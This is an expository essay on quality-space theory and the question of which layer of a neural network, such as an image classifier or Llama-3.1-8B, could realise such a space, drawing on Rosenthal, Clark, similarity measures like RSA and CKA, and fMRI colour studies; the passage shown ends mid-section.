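# Which Layer of a Neural Network Could Hold Its Quality Space

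## Quality spaces, layers and how similarity is measured inside a network

A quality space arranges the properties that a creature or system can tell apart so that more similar properties lie closer together. In colour space, the usual example, orange lies next to red and far from blue. Such spaces appeal to people who study perception because it is hard to say what red looks like but fairly easy to say which colours look more like it than others. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, traces the idea back through more than a century of psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, and credits the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal with bringing it into the science of consciousness. On the theory that Rosenthal defends, a perceptual state's place in such a space determines its mental quality, such as whether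 it is a seeing of red or of orange.

An artificial neural network also tells things apart, and anyone with access to it can measure how similar its internal states are to one another. These similarities might define a quality space for the network. But a network processes an input in successive layers, and two inputs that are close together in one layer may be far apart in the next. Anyone looking for the network's quality space therefore has to say which layer they are using.

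Asking which layer of a network could hold its quality space does not presuppose that the network has experiences. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, apply the theory to unconscious perception too, on the grounds that people can discriminate stimuli they are not aware of perceiving.

### How colours become a map

One way to map a quality space starts from the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can detect. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) defines two stimuli as one JND apart for a person if she can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. A person's answers vary near the threshold, so experimenters count two stimuli as distinct when she marks them as different on a set share of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes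 more.

To map the colours, the experimenter picks any colour, changes it by the smallest amount the person notices (one just-noticeable difference, or JND), and repeats the procedure from the new colour, in every direction in which light can vary. The space has an edge where a further change produces something the person cannot see at all. The number of JNDs between two colours measures how unlike they are. The results determine how many dimensions the map has, so the experimenter need not choose a number in advance. Young and colleagues explain that the map needs another dimension when some stimuli differ by one JND from each of several colours already in a row, and so fit nowhere in that row. Colour needs three dimensions: hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness.

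The other way is to ask people about similarity directly. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes a procedure in which a participant sees a blue patch and reports whether purple or orange is more like it. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) mentions other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three. After enough trials, the experimenter has a table with a row and a column for every stimulus, where each cell holds a number for how similar people find that pair. An algorithm called multidimensional scaling then looks for positions on a map, with as few dimensions as possible, so that the distances between points reproduce the numbers in the table.

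Hue forms a ring in a quality space because a straight line cannot reproduce the similarities people see between hues. The wavelengths of visible light do form a line, from violet at the short end to red at the long end. But violet looks more like red than green does, even though green is closer to red in wavelength. The purples, which no single wavelength produces, fill the gap between violet and red, so small steps from red through orange, yellow, green, blue, violet and purple lead back to red.

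So the map represents how the perceiver sees light, not the light's physical properties. Young and colleagues also note that different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same, and these mixtures share one location on the map however much they differ physically. The full space is lopsided because blues can look darker than yellows, and Paßler and Doerig describe its shape as an asymmetric cone.

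Researchers who need human colour distances seldom run new experiments. They use CIE-LAB, a standard coordinate system that describes each colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in CIE-LAB roughly follows how different they look to people. According to Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, about 2.3 CIE-LAB units amount to one just-noticeable difference (JND) under controlled conditions.

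### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The network's list for an input at a given layer is called the hidden state at that layer.

An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck, takes a list of pixel values as input. Its early layers combine values from small patches of neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine those results over larger areas. A final set of weights converts the last hidden state, called the pre-output layer, into ten scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's output class. In the simplest classifiers of this kind, each layer's output replaces the previous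 layer's.

The second case is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers. It is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at every layer. A prompt of ten tokens therefore produces 330 such lists, ten before the first layer and ten after each of the 32 layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

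As *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) stresses, a transformer layer adds to its input and does not replace it. If h(ℓ) is the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

and the state after layer 16 is the starting state plus everything that sixteen layers have added to it. This running sum of vectors is the residual stream. Later papers usually credit the picture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws out a consequence: the parts of a transformer have no other channel through which to affect one another, since each of them reads from the stream and writes its result back into it.

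After layer 32 little remains to be done. The model rescales the last state (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by one large matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as

p = softmax( W · norm( h(32) ) )

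with W for the matrix and, in the case of Llama, 32 for the last layer. So h(32) is the pre-output layer of the language model, as the state just before the ten class scores is for the classifier. In both, the final matrix is a read-out, which means any later process that takes a layer's state as its input. By the same definition layer 17 is a read-out of layer 16. Because networks differ in length, researchers often give a layer's position, its depth, as a percentage of the total: layer 16 of 32 lies at 50 per cent.

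### Reading a similarity structure off a layer

Kleiner describes a mathematical space as a set of points and relations between them. In a layer, the points are the hidden states, one for each input, and the relations are the distances between those states. A layer's similarity structure is the full set of pairwise similarities among its hidden states for a set of inputs. Obtaining it takes four steps.

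The first step is to choose the inputs. For image networks, these are pictures. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used 96, half of animate things and half of inanimate things. For language models, the inputs are words or phrases. Loyola and colleagues used people's descriptions of colours, from plain ones like "dark green" to fanciful ones like "garden's darkest night". *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 common English nouns.

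The researcher then runs the network on each input and records the hidden state at every layer. This is straightforward with a classifier, but a language model produces one state per token, so the researcher has to decide which state stands for the whole input. Loyola and colleagues average over all tokens in a description. Schiekiera and colleagues average over the noun's tokens, and because a noun's state depends on the text around it, they repeat the measurement in several settings. In one, the noun appears in a question about its meaning, and in another, they average its states over 50 sentences from the web.

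The third step computes a distance or a similarity for each pair of states. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two states and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Hidden states in a transformer tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes nearly every cosine high, so Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average state from each one before comparing them. The choice of measure is open to dispute. *THINGSvision* (2021), a software toolbox for this kind of work, offers four, which may rank the same pairs differently.

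Last, the results go into a table with a row and a column for every input. If the entries are distances, the diagonal is all zeros, since every state is at distance 0 from itself, and the two halves on either side mirror each other, so only one is needed. That half has 4,560 numbers for 96 pictures and about 12.5 million for 5,000 nouns, and Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 pairs for their comparisons.

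A table of this sort has the same form as the one that comes out of human similarity judgements, and this is what makes it possible to compare a layer with a person, or with another layer. Direct comparison of the hidden states would fail at once, because the 4,096 numbers in one network have no counterparts in a second network, let alone in a brain. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that tables of dissimilarities remove the need to match units at all: it is enough that both systems received the same stimuli. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, rests on this. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it as a way to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. For two tables of distances D and E, over the same stimuli,

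RSA(D, E) = correlation of D[i, j] with E[i, j], over all pairs with i < j

The condition i < j selects the upper triangle, so each pair counts once. The correlation can be Pearson or Spearman. Spearman correlation compares only how the two tables rank the pairs.

The other common score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing the layers of networks. Let X be the hidden states at one layer, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtraction of each column's mean. Let Y be the same for another layer or another network. In its simplest, linear form,

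CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks unlike RSA but does much the same job. Kornblith and colleagues show that its numerator equals the sum of products, cell by cell, of two similarity tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the intuitive reading: lay each centred table out as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two similarity structures are the same up to overall scale.

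Rotating all the states together or multiplying them all by one number leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them along only one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to stretching. They prove that a score unaffected by any reversible linear change would be the same for every layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, so it could not be used to distinguish those layers.

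### One network, many tables

In an invented example, one layer of the image classifier holds just two numbers for each photograph: (4, 0) for a red car, (4, 1) for a red apple and (0, 0) for a blue car. The next layer adds 6 to the second number for both cars and changes nothing else. The Euclidean distance between the red car and the red apple then rises from 1 to 5, while the distance between the two cars stays at 4. The red car is therefore closer to the apple in the earlier layer and closer to the blue car in the later one.

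| Pair | Distance at the first layer | Distance at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| red car and red apple | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| red car and blue car | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| red apple and blue car | 4.1 | 6.4 |

At the first layer, the red car's nearest neighbour is the apple, and one layer later it is the blue car. Three photographs are far too few for a serious comparison, but they can illustrate the formulas. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.5, and linear CKA for the two layers is 0.72. Neither result is a reason to call one column the network's own ordering and the other a by-product.

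The same problem arises on a larger scale in real networks. *Engineering Sentience* (2025) describes each layer of a deep network as a representation space in which the distance between two stimuli is easy to calculate. Llama-3.1-8B therefore yields 32 distance tables for the same 5,000 nouns, one for each layer. Loyola and colleagues compared the tables of six models with the CIE-LAB color space and found that the degree of match depended on the layer.

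A principled choice of layer needs a reason that would hold before anyone had looked at the tables, because one can always pick the layer whose table one likes best. There are four candidate answers.

- The pre-output layer counts. It is the last state before the scores, and in both running cases only a simple read-out separates it from what the network finally does. If a quality space has to do with the differences that a system can act on, this looks like the obvious place to find it.

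- One intermediate layer counts, perhaps one near the middle. The usual ground is that its table agrees best with some outside standard, such as human judgements or the network's own answers to questions about similarity. The standard then needs a defence of its own, as does the step from best agreement to being the quality space.

- A weighted combination of layers counts. One computes a table at every layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. Equal weights give a plain average, and Schiekiera and colleagues average in this way when they pool the tables of several models, across all layers, into one reference table. Other weights have to come from somewhere, and fitting them to human judgements may yield a good model of people without saying much about the network.

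- No layer counts. Perhaps the quality space belongs to the system as a whole, to what it can and cannot tell apart, so that a single stage of processing is the wrong place to look for it. Or perhaps distances at a layer mean nothing until some read-out uses them. Paßler and Doerig argue something close to this for brains: a pattern of activity, taken apart from the processing around it, leaves open what the experience is an experience of.

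## What quality-space theory requires of a layer

Rosenthal developed quality-space theory for people and other animals. Applying it to a network requires separating what it implies about a perceiver's inner states from what it implies about the perceiver's abilities. Most of the theory concerns abilities, so it constrains inner states less than someone looking for the right layer might hope.

### From telling stimuli apart to mental qualities

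People know their mental qualities partly from how their experiences appear to them, but Rosenthal argues that reports of this kind are hard to check. An experimenter can show someone the same colour patch twice but cannot ensure that it produces the same quality both times. Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when they went by their subjective impression than when they simply matched the objects. Mental qualities also let a perceiver tell objects apart, so he builds the quality space from that ability instead, in four steps.

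1. A perceiver who tells two stimuli apart must be in a different state for each. If both put her in the same state, she would have nothing to tell them apart by.
2. A map built from her JNDs has a place for every stimulus of a given type, such as every colour, that she can discriminate.
3. By the first step, stimuli at different places on the map put her in different states, so the map of the stimuli is also a map of the states.
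4. Mental qualities are the properties of those states that enable her to discriminate the stimuli. Each quality takes the place on the map that its stimulus has.

The fourth and last step is a definition, and most of the disagreement about the theory concerns it. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, defends it first for conscious perception, where he thinks people plainly tell colours apart by a difference in quality. We can't start from conscious perception with a network. A light meter also goes into different states for different stimuli, and few people would credit it with mental qualities. The first three steps apply unchanged to a network, but from the fourth we can conclude only that if a network has mental qualities, they are whatever properties of its states enable it to discriminate.

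Rosenthal then argues that the same qualities occur in perception that is not conscious. *Colour constancy for an unseen surface* (Norman, Akins and colleagues, 2014) provides one piece of evidence. In the study, people did not consciously see a coloured stimulus, the prime, because a second stimulus, the mask, hid it. Because the two appeared under different lighting, the prime could match the mask in surface colour, which belongs to the object, or in reflected colour, which depends on the light reaching the eye. The prime influenced responses to the mask when their surface colours matched, but not when their reflected colours did. The visual system had evidently allowed for the lighting on the unseen prime. Rosenthal concludes that the conscious and unconscious perceptions shared a colour quality.

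Rosenthal also relies on an experiment that the philosopher Diana Raffman reported in 2011. People saw pairs of neighbouring colour patches that were either identical or differed by less than they could consciously notice, with every difference being towards longer wavelengths. When someone called two patches the same, a disk appeared, and the person adjusted its hue to match them. The settings shifted more or less systematically with the wavelengths, even though people had just judged the patches identical. Because the patches were in plain view, he infers that a conscious quality can have unconscious aspects, and that people can discriminate finer differences than they are aware of.

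A critic can answer that only conscious states have qualities and that lower-level, non-mental processing handles unconscious discrimination. Rosenthal replies that if such processing sufficed for unconscious discrimination, it could do the same job in conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then contribute nothing. This reply works well against anyone who thinks of qualities as something added to the processing, but less well against someone who thinks the processing itself counts as a mental quality only when it is conscious, because on that view the quality contributes to discrimination whenever it occurs. The search for a network's quality space can leave consciousness aside only if Rosenthal is right that unconscious states can have qualities.

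### Abilities of the whole network and states of one layer

Rosenthal notes that no two people discriminate exactly alike and that one person's ability changes over time, so testing for JNDs always means testing one individual at a time. He accepts any sign that the individual registers a difference, including forced choices and effects of priming, and for animals without language he suggests training them to respond differently to different stimuli. Because the whole perceiver does all these things, a quality space built from them describes the individual rather than any part of the individual.

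In a network, the individual with the quality space would be the whole system from input to output, and the space would represent which inputs that system can tell apart. No layer has a quality space in that sense. At most, a layer can contain the states that realise the space, meaning the states whose differences let the network discriminate between inputs. This is an inference from Rosenthal's argument, and it gives some support to the answer that no layer qualifies.

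Quality-space theory also raises the question of what it takes for a network to tell two inputs apart. If only the image classifier's top class counts, it cannot discriminate between a green frog and a brown one, since it labels both "frog". If its ten scores count, it can discriminate between almost any two photographs, because a network without random noise will usually give them scores that differ at some decimal place. A language model that draws its next token at random from the probabilities it computes varies from trial to trial, as people do, so one could ask it repeatedly whether two colours are the same and apply the usual percentage threshold. Rosenthal is willing to accept any sign of a difference, which would favour using the scores over the top class, but someone would then have to choose how large a difference in scores should count.

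If this is settled, the first step of the argument implies that any two inputs the network distinguishes must produce different states at the layer in question. When the layers form a single chain, every layer meets this requirement, because each layer computes its states from those of the layer before it and cannot restore a difference that was lost there. In a language model, this holds for the states of all the prompt's tokens taken together.

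An early layer of the classifier may keep differences between pixels that have no effect on any output. Rosenthal deals with the human version of this, stimuli that differ physically but that a person cannot tell apart, by giving them a single small region of the space. Reading the network's space off an early layer would likewise require merging the states that the network does not discriminate between. Fewer states would probably need merging at the pre-output layer, where only the final matrix remains. That is a practical reason to prefer the pre-output layer, but the theory does not require a layer's states to match the network's discriminations this closely in order to realise the space.

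Distances within a layer matter even less to the theory. Rosenthal's only measure of similarity is the number of JNDs between stimuli. Suppose four invented shades, *a* to *d*, lie in a row, each one JND from the next, and their states at some layer sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2: *a* at (0, 0), *b* at (0, 2), *c* at (2, 2) and *d* at (2, 0). In the layer, *a* and *d* are 2 apart, the same distance as any two neighbouring shades, but by Rosenthal's measure they are three steps apart. The four states differ, which is all the network needs to tell the shades apart, so the layer could realise the space even though its distances don't match the order of the similarities.

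### Clark's version, in which distances matter

Clark's *Sensory Qualities* (1993) is a good test of this reading because Clark builds the space differently. He draws on psychophysics and the neurophysiology of the senses to try to explain, in non-qualitative terms, how things look and feel to a perceiver. He agrees with Rosenthal that a quality's relations to other qualities make it the quality it is, but he takes relative similarity as the basic relation, the kind of comparison that multidimensional scaling takes as input.

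Rosenthal objects that this makes every quality depend on its relations to all the others in the space. On his own account, a quality depends only on its immediate neighbours, the ones a perceiver can barely distinguish from it. He also doubts that people have a clear idea of relative similarity in general. Orange is clearly more like red than like green, but he asks whether red is more like turquoise or forest green, and it is not obvious what would count as the right answer.

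Clark, as Rosenthal reports, argues against measuring similarity by counting JNDs because stimuli one JND apart are not always the same distance apart. Rosenthal accepts that the distance varies but thinks this is a minor problem compared with the faults of any other measure. The philosopher Holger Lyre has argued that JNDs give only pairwise discriminations, which cannot put experiences in order. Rosenthal answers that an experience of red consists in things appearing as they do when one sees something red, so the order of the stimuli carries over to the experiences. Counting steps along a chain of JNDs does give an order, but whether people would report the same order for distant pairs, such as red and turquoise, is an empirical question that his definition cannot settle.

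Clark's version still takes its evidence from the whole perceiver. For people, the evidence is their judgments of which samples are alike. For animals that cannot report, Clark uses the philosopher W. V. Quine's proposal that *a* is more similar to *b* than to *c* if an animal trained to respond to *a* goes on to respond to *b* but not to *c*. The same test could work on a network, by training it to give some new output for *a* and then presenting *b* and *c*. Rosenthal's main complaint about the proposal, that the results depend heavily on which response the experimenter trains, would probably apply to networks too.

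Clark, however, gives inner states a larger role by treating sensory qualities as qualities of sensations. *A Theory of Sentience* (Clark 2000) calls for a space whose defining relations "mention no stimuli", a phrase that Rosenthal quotes. If relations among inner states define the space, then a stage of processing that arranges those states in the wrong order cannot realise it. The layer with the four shades at the corners of a square would fail. Clark's theory could therefore rank layers where Rosenthal's cannot.

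The disagreement affects how much weight a high RSA score deserves, since RSA compares distances. On Clark's version, a layer whose distances agree with the perceiver's similarity judgements is a candidate for where the space is realised. On Rosenthal's version, the same agreement reflects only how the network happens to encode its inputs, and a layer with a worse score could discriminate equally well. Rosenthal accepts multidimensional scaling as a practical shortcut, because nobody would map all the colours one JND at a time, and denies only that similarity judgements make a quality what it is.

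### Where the similarities enter experience

Rosenthal's theory of qualities is separate from his theory of consciousness, but Fleming and Shea connect the two topics. They start from the hypothesis that similarity relations are part of what an experience is like, and ask how theories of consciousness could accommodate it. They distinguish two versions of the hypothesis.

According to the instantiated-relations version, a person experiences only relations between things she is currently experiencing. Someone who sees a red patch beside an orange one experiences their similarity, but not how either relates to blue. Fleming and Shea compare a single experience to the mercury level in a thermometer, which belongs to an ordered series of possible levels but does not represent the others.

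The whole-structure version makes a stronger claim, that the layout of the entire space affects what it is like to be at any one point in it. It is like the blue dot on a smartphone map, which shows where the user is in relation to everywhere else on the screen. A larger map would give the same dot a different content. Fleming and Shea attribute one consequence to Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who defends a version of this idea. He holds that a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour.

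An experiment could in principle test whether an experience depends on the whole coding space or only on the current activity pattern. A researcher would alter part of the brain's coding space, then artificially recreate the exact activity pattern that used to accompany, say, a certain red. If the whole structure matters, the experience should differ even though the pattern is the same. Fleming and Shea find a hint of this in a study where training strengthened the connections between two points in the visual field, after which people also perceived the distance between other, untrained points differently. The evidence is indirect because the training may have changed the activity patterns too.

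Fleming and Shea sort theories of consciousness by where in the brain they locate the content of an experience. Localist theories locate it in the sensory areas. Each pattern of activity there is a point in a space of possible patterns, and recordings from macaque monkeys fit a face space of 50 dimensions. When people look at a picture for a long time, overall activity in visual cortex fades while the similarities between the patterns for different pictures stay stable, as one would expect if the similarities carried the experience. Fleming and Shea mention in passing that the early layers of deep networks trained on visual tasks show a similar geometry.

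Full-content theories hold that a sensory content becomes conscious only when another system represents it again in full. One is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory, in which a network of frontal and parietal areas broadcasts a copy to the rest of the brain. Another is Rosenthal's account of consciousness, in which a person has a thought about where her perceptual state lies in the quality space. Such theories can easily allow for experienced relations between things present together, but they have trouble with the whole-structure version, because the second system would have to represent the entire space again.

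Lean theories don't require a second copy of the sensory content. The content and its similarities stay in the sensory areas, and some further process makes the content conscious by marking it as reliable or by sharing it among many areas for a fraction of a second. Lean theories are compatible with either version of the hypothesis.

Lau's view falls between full-content and lean theories. He proposes a mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, that monitors sensory signals and classifies them as reflecting the outside world, imagination or noise. It refers to sensory states through indices, which work somewhat like addresses, and similarities among the indices encode implicit knowledge of how the sensory areas are organised. According to Lau, these similarities determine what an experience is like, even if they differ from the similarities among the sensory states themselves.

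### From theories of the brain to layers

Fleming and Shea write about brains, so using their classification to choose a layer in a neural network is an inference. The inference has some support for image networks. *Engineering Sentience* cites work by Kriegeskorte that found a correspondence between successive layers of a deep network and successive stages of the visual cortex. The comparison is much looser for a language model that takes in only text, because it has no obvious counterpart to sensory areas.

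| Theory | Where the similarities lie in a brain | Nearest counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Sensory areas | Early or intermediate layers, perhaps different ones for colour and shape |
| Full-content | A second system that repeats the sensory content | A later layer that repeats the content for many other parts to use |
| Lean | Sensory areas, with a separate process that marks or shares their content | The same layers as for localist theories, if another part marks or shares their states |
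| Lau's index view | Indices in a monitoring mechanism | A separate monitor outside the main chain of layers |

None of the four points clearly to the pre-output layer. An intermediate layer is a better match for a workspace, because a workspace broadcasts to many other systems and many later layers read what an intermediate layer leaves in the residual stream. The pre-output layer draws on everything before it, but in Llama-3.1-8B only one matrix reads the final state before the model produces its next token. The residual stream also makes it harder to distinguish full-content theories from lean ones. Later layers add to the stream, so much of what an early layer wrote may still be there, and it is unclear whether this is a second representation or the first one still in place.

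The brain evidence does not favour late stages either. Fleming and Shea report that prefrontal codes stretch or compress a sensory dimension depending on whether it matters for the current task, and suggest that these codes may be less closely tied to what an experience is like. A similar doubt applies to a classifier's last hidden layer, which serves only the task of sorting pictures into ten classes. But Fleming and Shea leave the question open, because people's similarity judgements also change with attention and task.

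Rosenthal's higher-order theory also requires a state that is about the system's own perceptual state, and an ordinary image classifier has no part whose job is to represent its other parts. A supporter would have to say that none of its layers has conscious qualities, although some may have unconscious ones. If a system had both perceptual states and states about them, there would be two answers to which layer counts. Rosenthal cites an experiment by John Grimes in which 18 per cent of participants failed to notice when a prominent object changed from green to red during an eye movement. He argues that their visual states then had the quality of red while their awareness was still of green. A similarity measure based on their visual states would therefore have placed that moment at a different point in colour space from one based on their awareness.

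The difference between the instantiated-relations and whole-structure versions matters just as much for reading a layer's table. A researcher fills in the table for 5,000 nouns by running the model thousands of times, so most of the states in it never exist together. On the instantiated-relations version, the distances between them are not relations that the model could experience. They only describe the range each state belongs to, like the scale on the thermometer. The relations that do occur together are those among the tokens of one prompt or the parts of one picture. On the whole-structure version, the full table is the right object, but the hidden state alone is not enough to realise a quality. Fleming and Shea suggest that an activity pattern and the brain network around it jointly realise the experience. The counterpart in a model would be a hidden state together with the weights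 that determine which other states the layer can reach.

### Can smooth coding pick out a layer?

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientific theories of consciousness and drew from them a list of indicators, properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious if the theory behind them is right. One indicator, from higher-order theories such as Lau's, is "sparse and smooth coding generating a quality space". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) counts 14 indicators in the 2023 report and describes a 2025 follow-up in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which presents the method more formally and argues that it can extend to theories on which computation alone is not enough for consciousness.

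A code is sparse if only a few units respond to any one stimulus. It is smooth if its contents lie on a continuum, so that similar stimuli produce overlapping activity. Two shades of red then share many active units, but a shade of blue shares few with either. Natural codes need not be smooth. The mantis shrimp seems to code colours as separate categories that its visual system either detects or does not. In such a code, red is no nearer to purple than to green.

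Smoothness arises in artificial networks with almost no extra design. *Engineering Sentience* lists the smooth representation space at each layer among the most important features of deep networks. It links this smoothness to the ability to handle new inputs, since a later layer can interpret an unfamiliar pattern if it resembles patterns from training. The agreement between the two works is not independent evidence, because Eric Elmoznino contributed to both.

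Smoothness cannot select a layer if every layer gives a smooth space. All 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would qualify. So would the layers of an untrained network, because a network with random weights also turns small changes in its input into small changes in its hidden states. Smoothness also does not determine which things are similar. In the earlier example of the two cars and the apple, both layers could have smooth spaces, even though the red car is closest to the apple in one and to the blue car in the other.

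This is acceptable for Butlin and colleagues' purposes, because they are assessing whole systems, and a system can qualify by having a smooth space somewhere inside it. But it makes the indicator weak evidence about any particular deep network, and no evidence for choosing one of its layers over another.

Sparseness might be a better criterion, since layers can differ in how many of their units are active at once. But sparseness comes in degrees, so the criterion would need a threshold. It is also unclear why the sparsest layer should hold the quality space. In Lau's theory, sparse coding is useful because it gives each sensory state a distinctive address that a monitoring mechanism can refer to, and this reason doesn't apply to a network without such a mechanism.

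*Engineering Sentience*, which Lau co-wrote, requires more than smoothness. It proposes that a signal is qualitative only if the agent can immediately reflect and act on it, it reflects the agent's own state, and it has a well-defined position among other signals. The second condition excludes knowledge learned only from other people's descriptions. A language model can correctly state that red is more like pink than like blue because people have written this, just as someone blind from birth can know it, but this need not reveal how similar the model's own states are. Under the first condition, the similarities must be directly accessible to what the paper calls a central processing system, the part of an agent that reasons and chooses actions. It is not enough that a researcher can calculate them from a layer's states.

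Direct access could in principle single out the layer that the central system reads from. The paper's proposed design separates a perceptual network from a reasoning system, but Llama-3.1-8B has no such division. Each layer's state is the input to the next, so if being an input were enough for access, every layer would again meet the condition. The condition selects a layer only if one can also show which similarities in its state later processing uses.

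## Locating a quality space in the brain: best match and actual use

The brain also has several stages that could hold its quality space. Signals from the eye pass through a series of areas in the visual cortex, beginning with V1 at the back of the head, and several of these areas respond differently to different colours. A researcher can use a brain scanner to compute a similarity table for each area, as for each layer of a network. A common answer is to pick the area whose table best matches how people order colours. Critics of that answer have worked out what other conditions an area would have to meet, and most of their points also apply to networks.

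### Colour in V1 and V4

The standard example is Brouwer and Heeger (2009), *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Five people viewed ring-shaped patterns in eight colours, each for 1.5 seconds. The colours were equally light and evenly spaced around a circle in CIE-LAB, so they differed only in hue. Participants watched a stream of black and white letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white one; they did not judge the colours.

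Brouwer and Heeger first tested how well they could identify the colour on the screen from the activity in each brain area. They trained a classifier on all but one of the scanning runs and tested it on the remaining run, where chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent. With data from all five people combined, its accuracy was 93 per cent using activity in V1, but only 32 per cent using MT+, an area that responds to motion. It also clearly beat chance with V2 and V3, and with V4 and VO1, which lie further along the visual pathway. The average response of an area did not reliably distinguish the colours, so the classifier must have relied on the pattern across voxels.

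For each area, they then plotted the eight colours on the two dimensions along which the area's patterns varied most. They checked whether each colour's two nearest neighbours in the plot were also its neighbours on the colour circle, which gives a score out of 16. In V4 and VO1, similar colours produced similar patterns, and the plot ran through the hues in order. No other area showed this, including V1, which had the most consistent patterns when a colour was repeated.

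The area with the best colour decoding therefore did not order the colours as people do. A further test suggests that such an ordering helps identify new colours. Brouwer and Heeger left one colour out of the training data and tried to identify it with a second model, which treats each voxel as a mixture of six idealised colour channels. Accuracy fell from 81 to 45 per cent in V1, from 64 to 43 in V2 and from 61 to 34 in V3. V4 and VO1 gave the best results for the missing colours, with no significant drop. If an area keeps similar colours together, a new colour falls between familiar ones, and the model can estimate its position.

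The match in V4 is fairly loose. The score depends only on which colours are neighbours, so it reflects the order of eight widely spaced hues but not the distances between them. Brouwer and Heeger also compared V4 with a standard colour circle, because they collected no similarity judgements from the people they scanned. V1's lead in decoding may not hold generally. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* describes optical imaging of monkey cortex in which decoding of eight hues improved from V1 to V2 to V4.

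### From a filter to a ranking

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, use this experiment to illustrate a rule for finding the brain activity that underlies an experience. Much brain activity reliably accompanies an experience without being its basis. It may come just before or after the experience, or share a cause with it. They call such activity a merely statistical correlate. To distinguish it from the proper correlate, they propose a structural similarity constraint, which requires the proper correlate of a domain of experience, such as colour, to preserve the similarities and differences within that domain. The constraint rules out V1 activity as the proper correlate of colour experience, but not V4 activity.

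The constraint rests on a position that Fink and colleagues call neurophenomenal structuralism, which Holger Lyre, one of the three, set out as a research programme in 2022. On this view, an experience is the experience it is because of its relations to other experiences, and relations among brain states mirror those relations. Researchers would therefore have to find a neural system whose possible states correspond to the whole colour space before they could look for the basis of a single shade of red. The view also implies that people with red–green colour blindness experience all colours differently, not only red and green, because their whole space has a different shape. Fink and colleagues therefore recommend mapping each person's own space before looking for its counterpart in that person's brain, which Brouwer and Heeger did not do.

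Mirroring here means that there is a mapping from neural states to experiences that covers every experience in the domain and preserves the relations between them. Several neural states may map onto one experience, because people still see colours as before after some of their neurons have died.

The same definition can apply to a layer, with "closer to this than to that" as the relation. The four invented shades whose states sit at the corners of a square would fail, as they do on Clark's version. An early layer could still pass even though it keeps surplus differences, because several states may map onto one quality.

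Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, adds that the method can help separate conscious from unconscious processing, since some systems, such as V1, process information about a stimulus without arranging it as experience does. Fleming and Shea also accept the inference to V4, and point out that it does not depend on structuralism. Even if the similarities between colours were incidental to colour experience, they would still be a clue to where the brain produces it. Someone looking for a network's quality space could likewise use the method without first deciding what makes a quality the quality it is.

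Fink and colleagues state the constraint as a filter that rules out areas, and more than one may remain, as V4 and VO1 do here. But noisy recordings never preserve a structure perfectly, so areas pass to a greater or lesser degree, and the filter easily turns into a ranking. Paßler and Doerig describe it as a ranking, in which many areas are compared with the quality space and the one with the best fit probably underlies the experience. A ranking always puts one candidate first, even if all of them fit badly or the first is barely ahead, and this is a real risk with 32 layers to compare.

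### Why the best match may be the wrong place

The most direct objection goes back to a 2012 paper by Aru and colleagues on neural correlates in general. Whatever comes just before or after the true basis of an experience will tend to correlate with the experience too. Paßler and Doerig extend this point to similarity structures, noting that several areas show some correspondence in Brouwer and Heeger's data. They see no reason to assume that only the area with the highest score matters.

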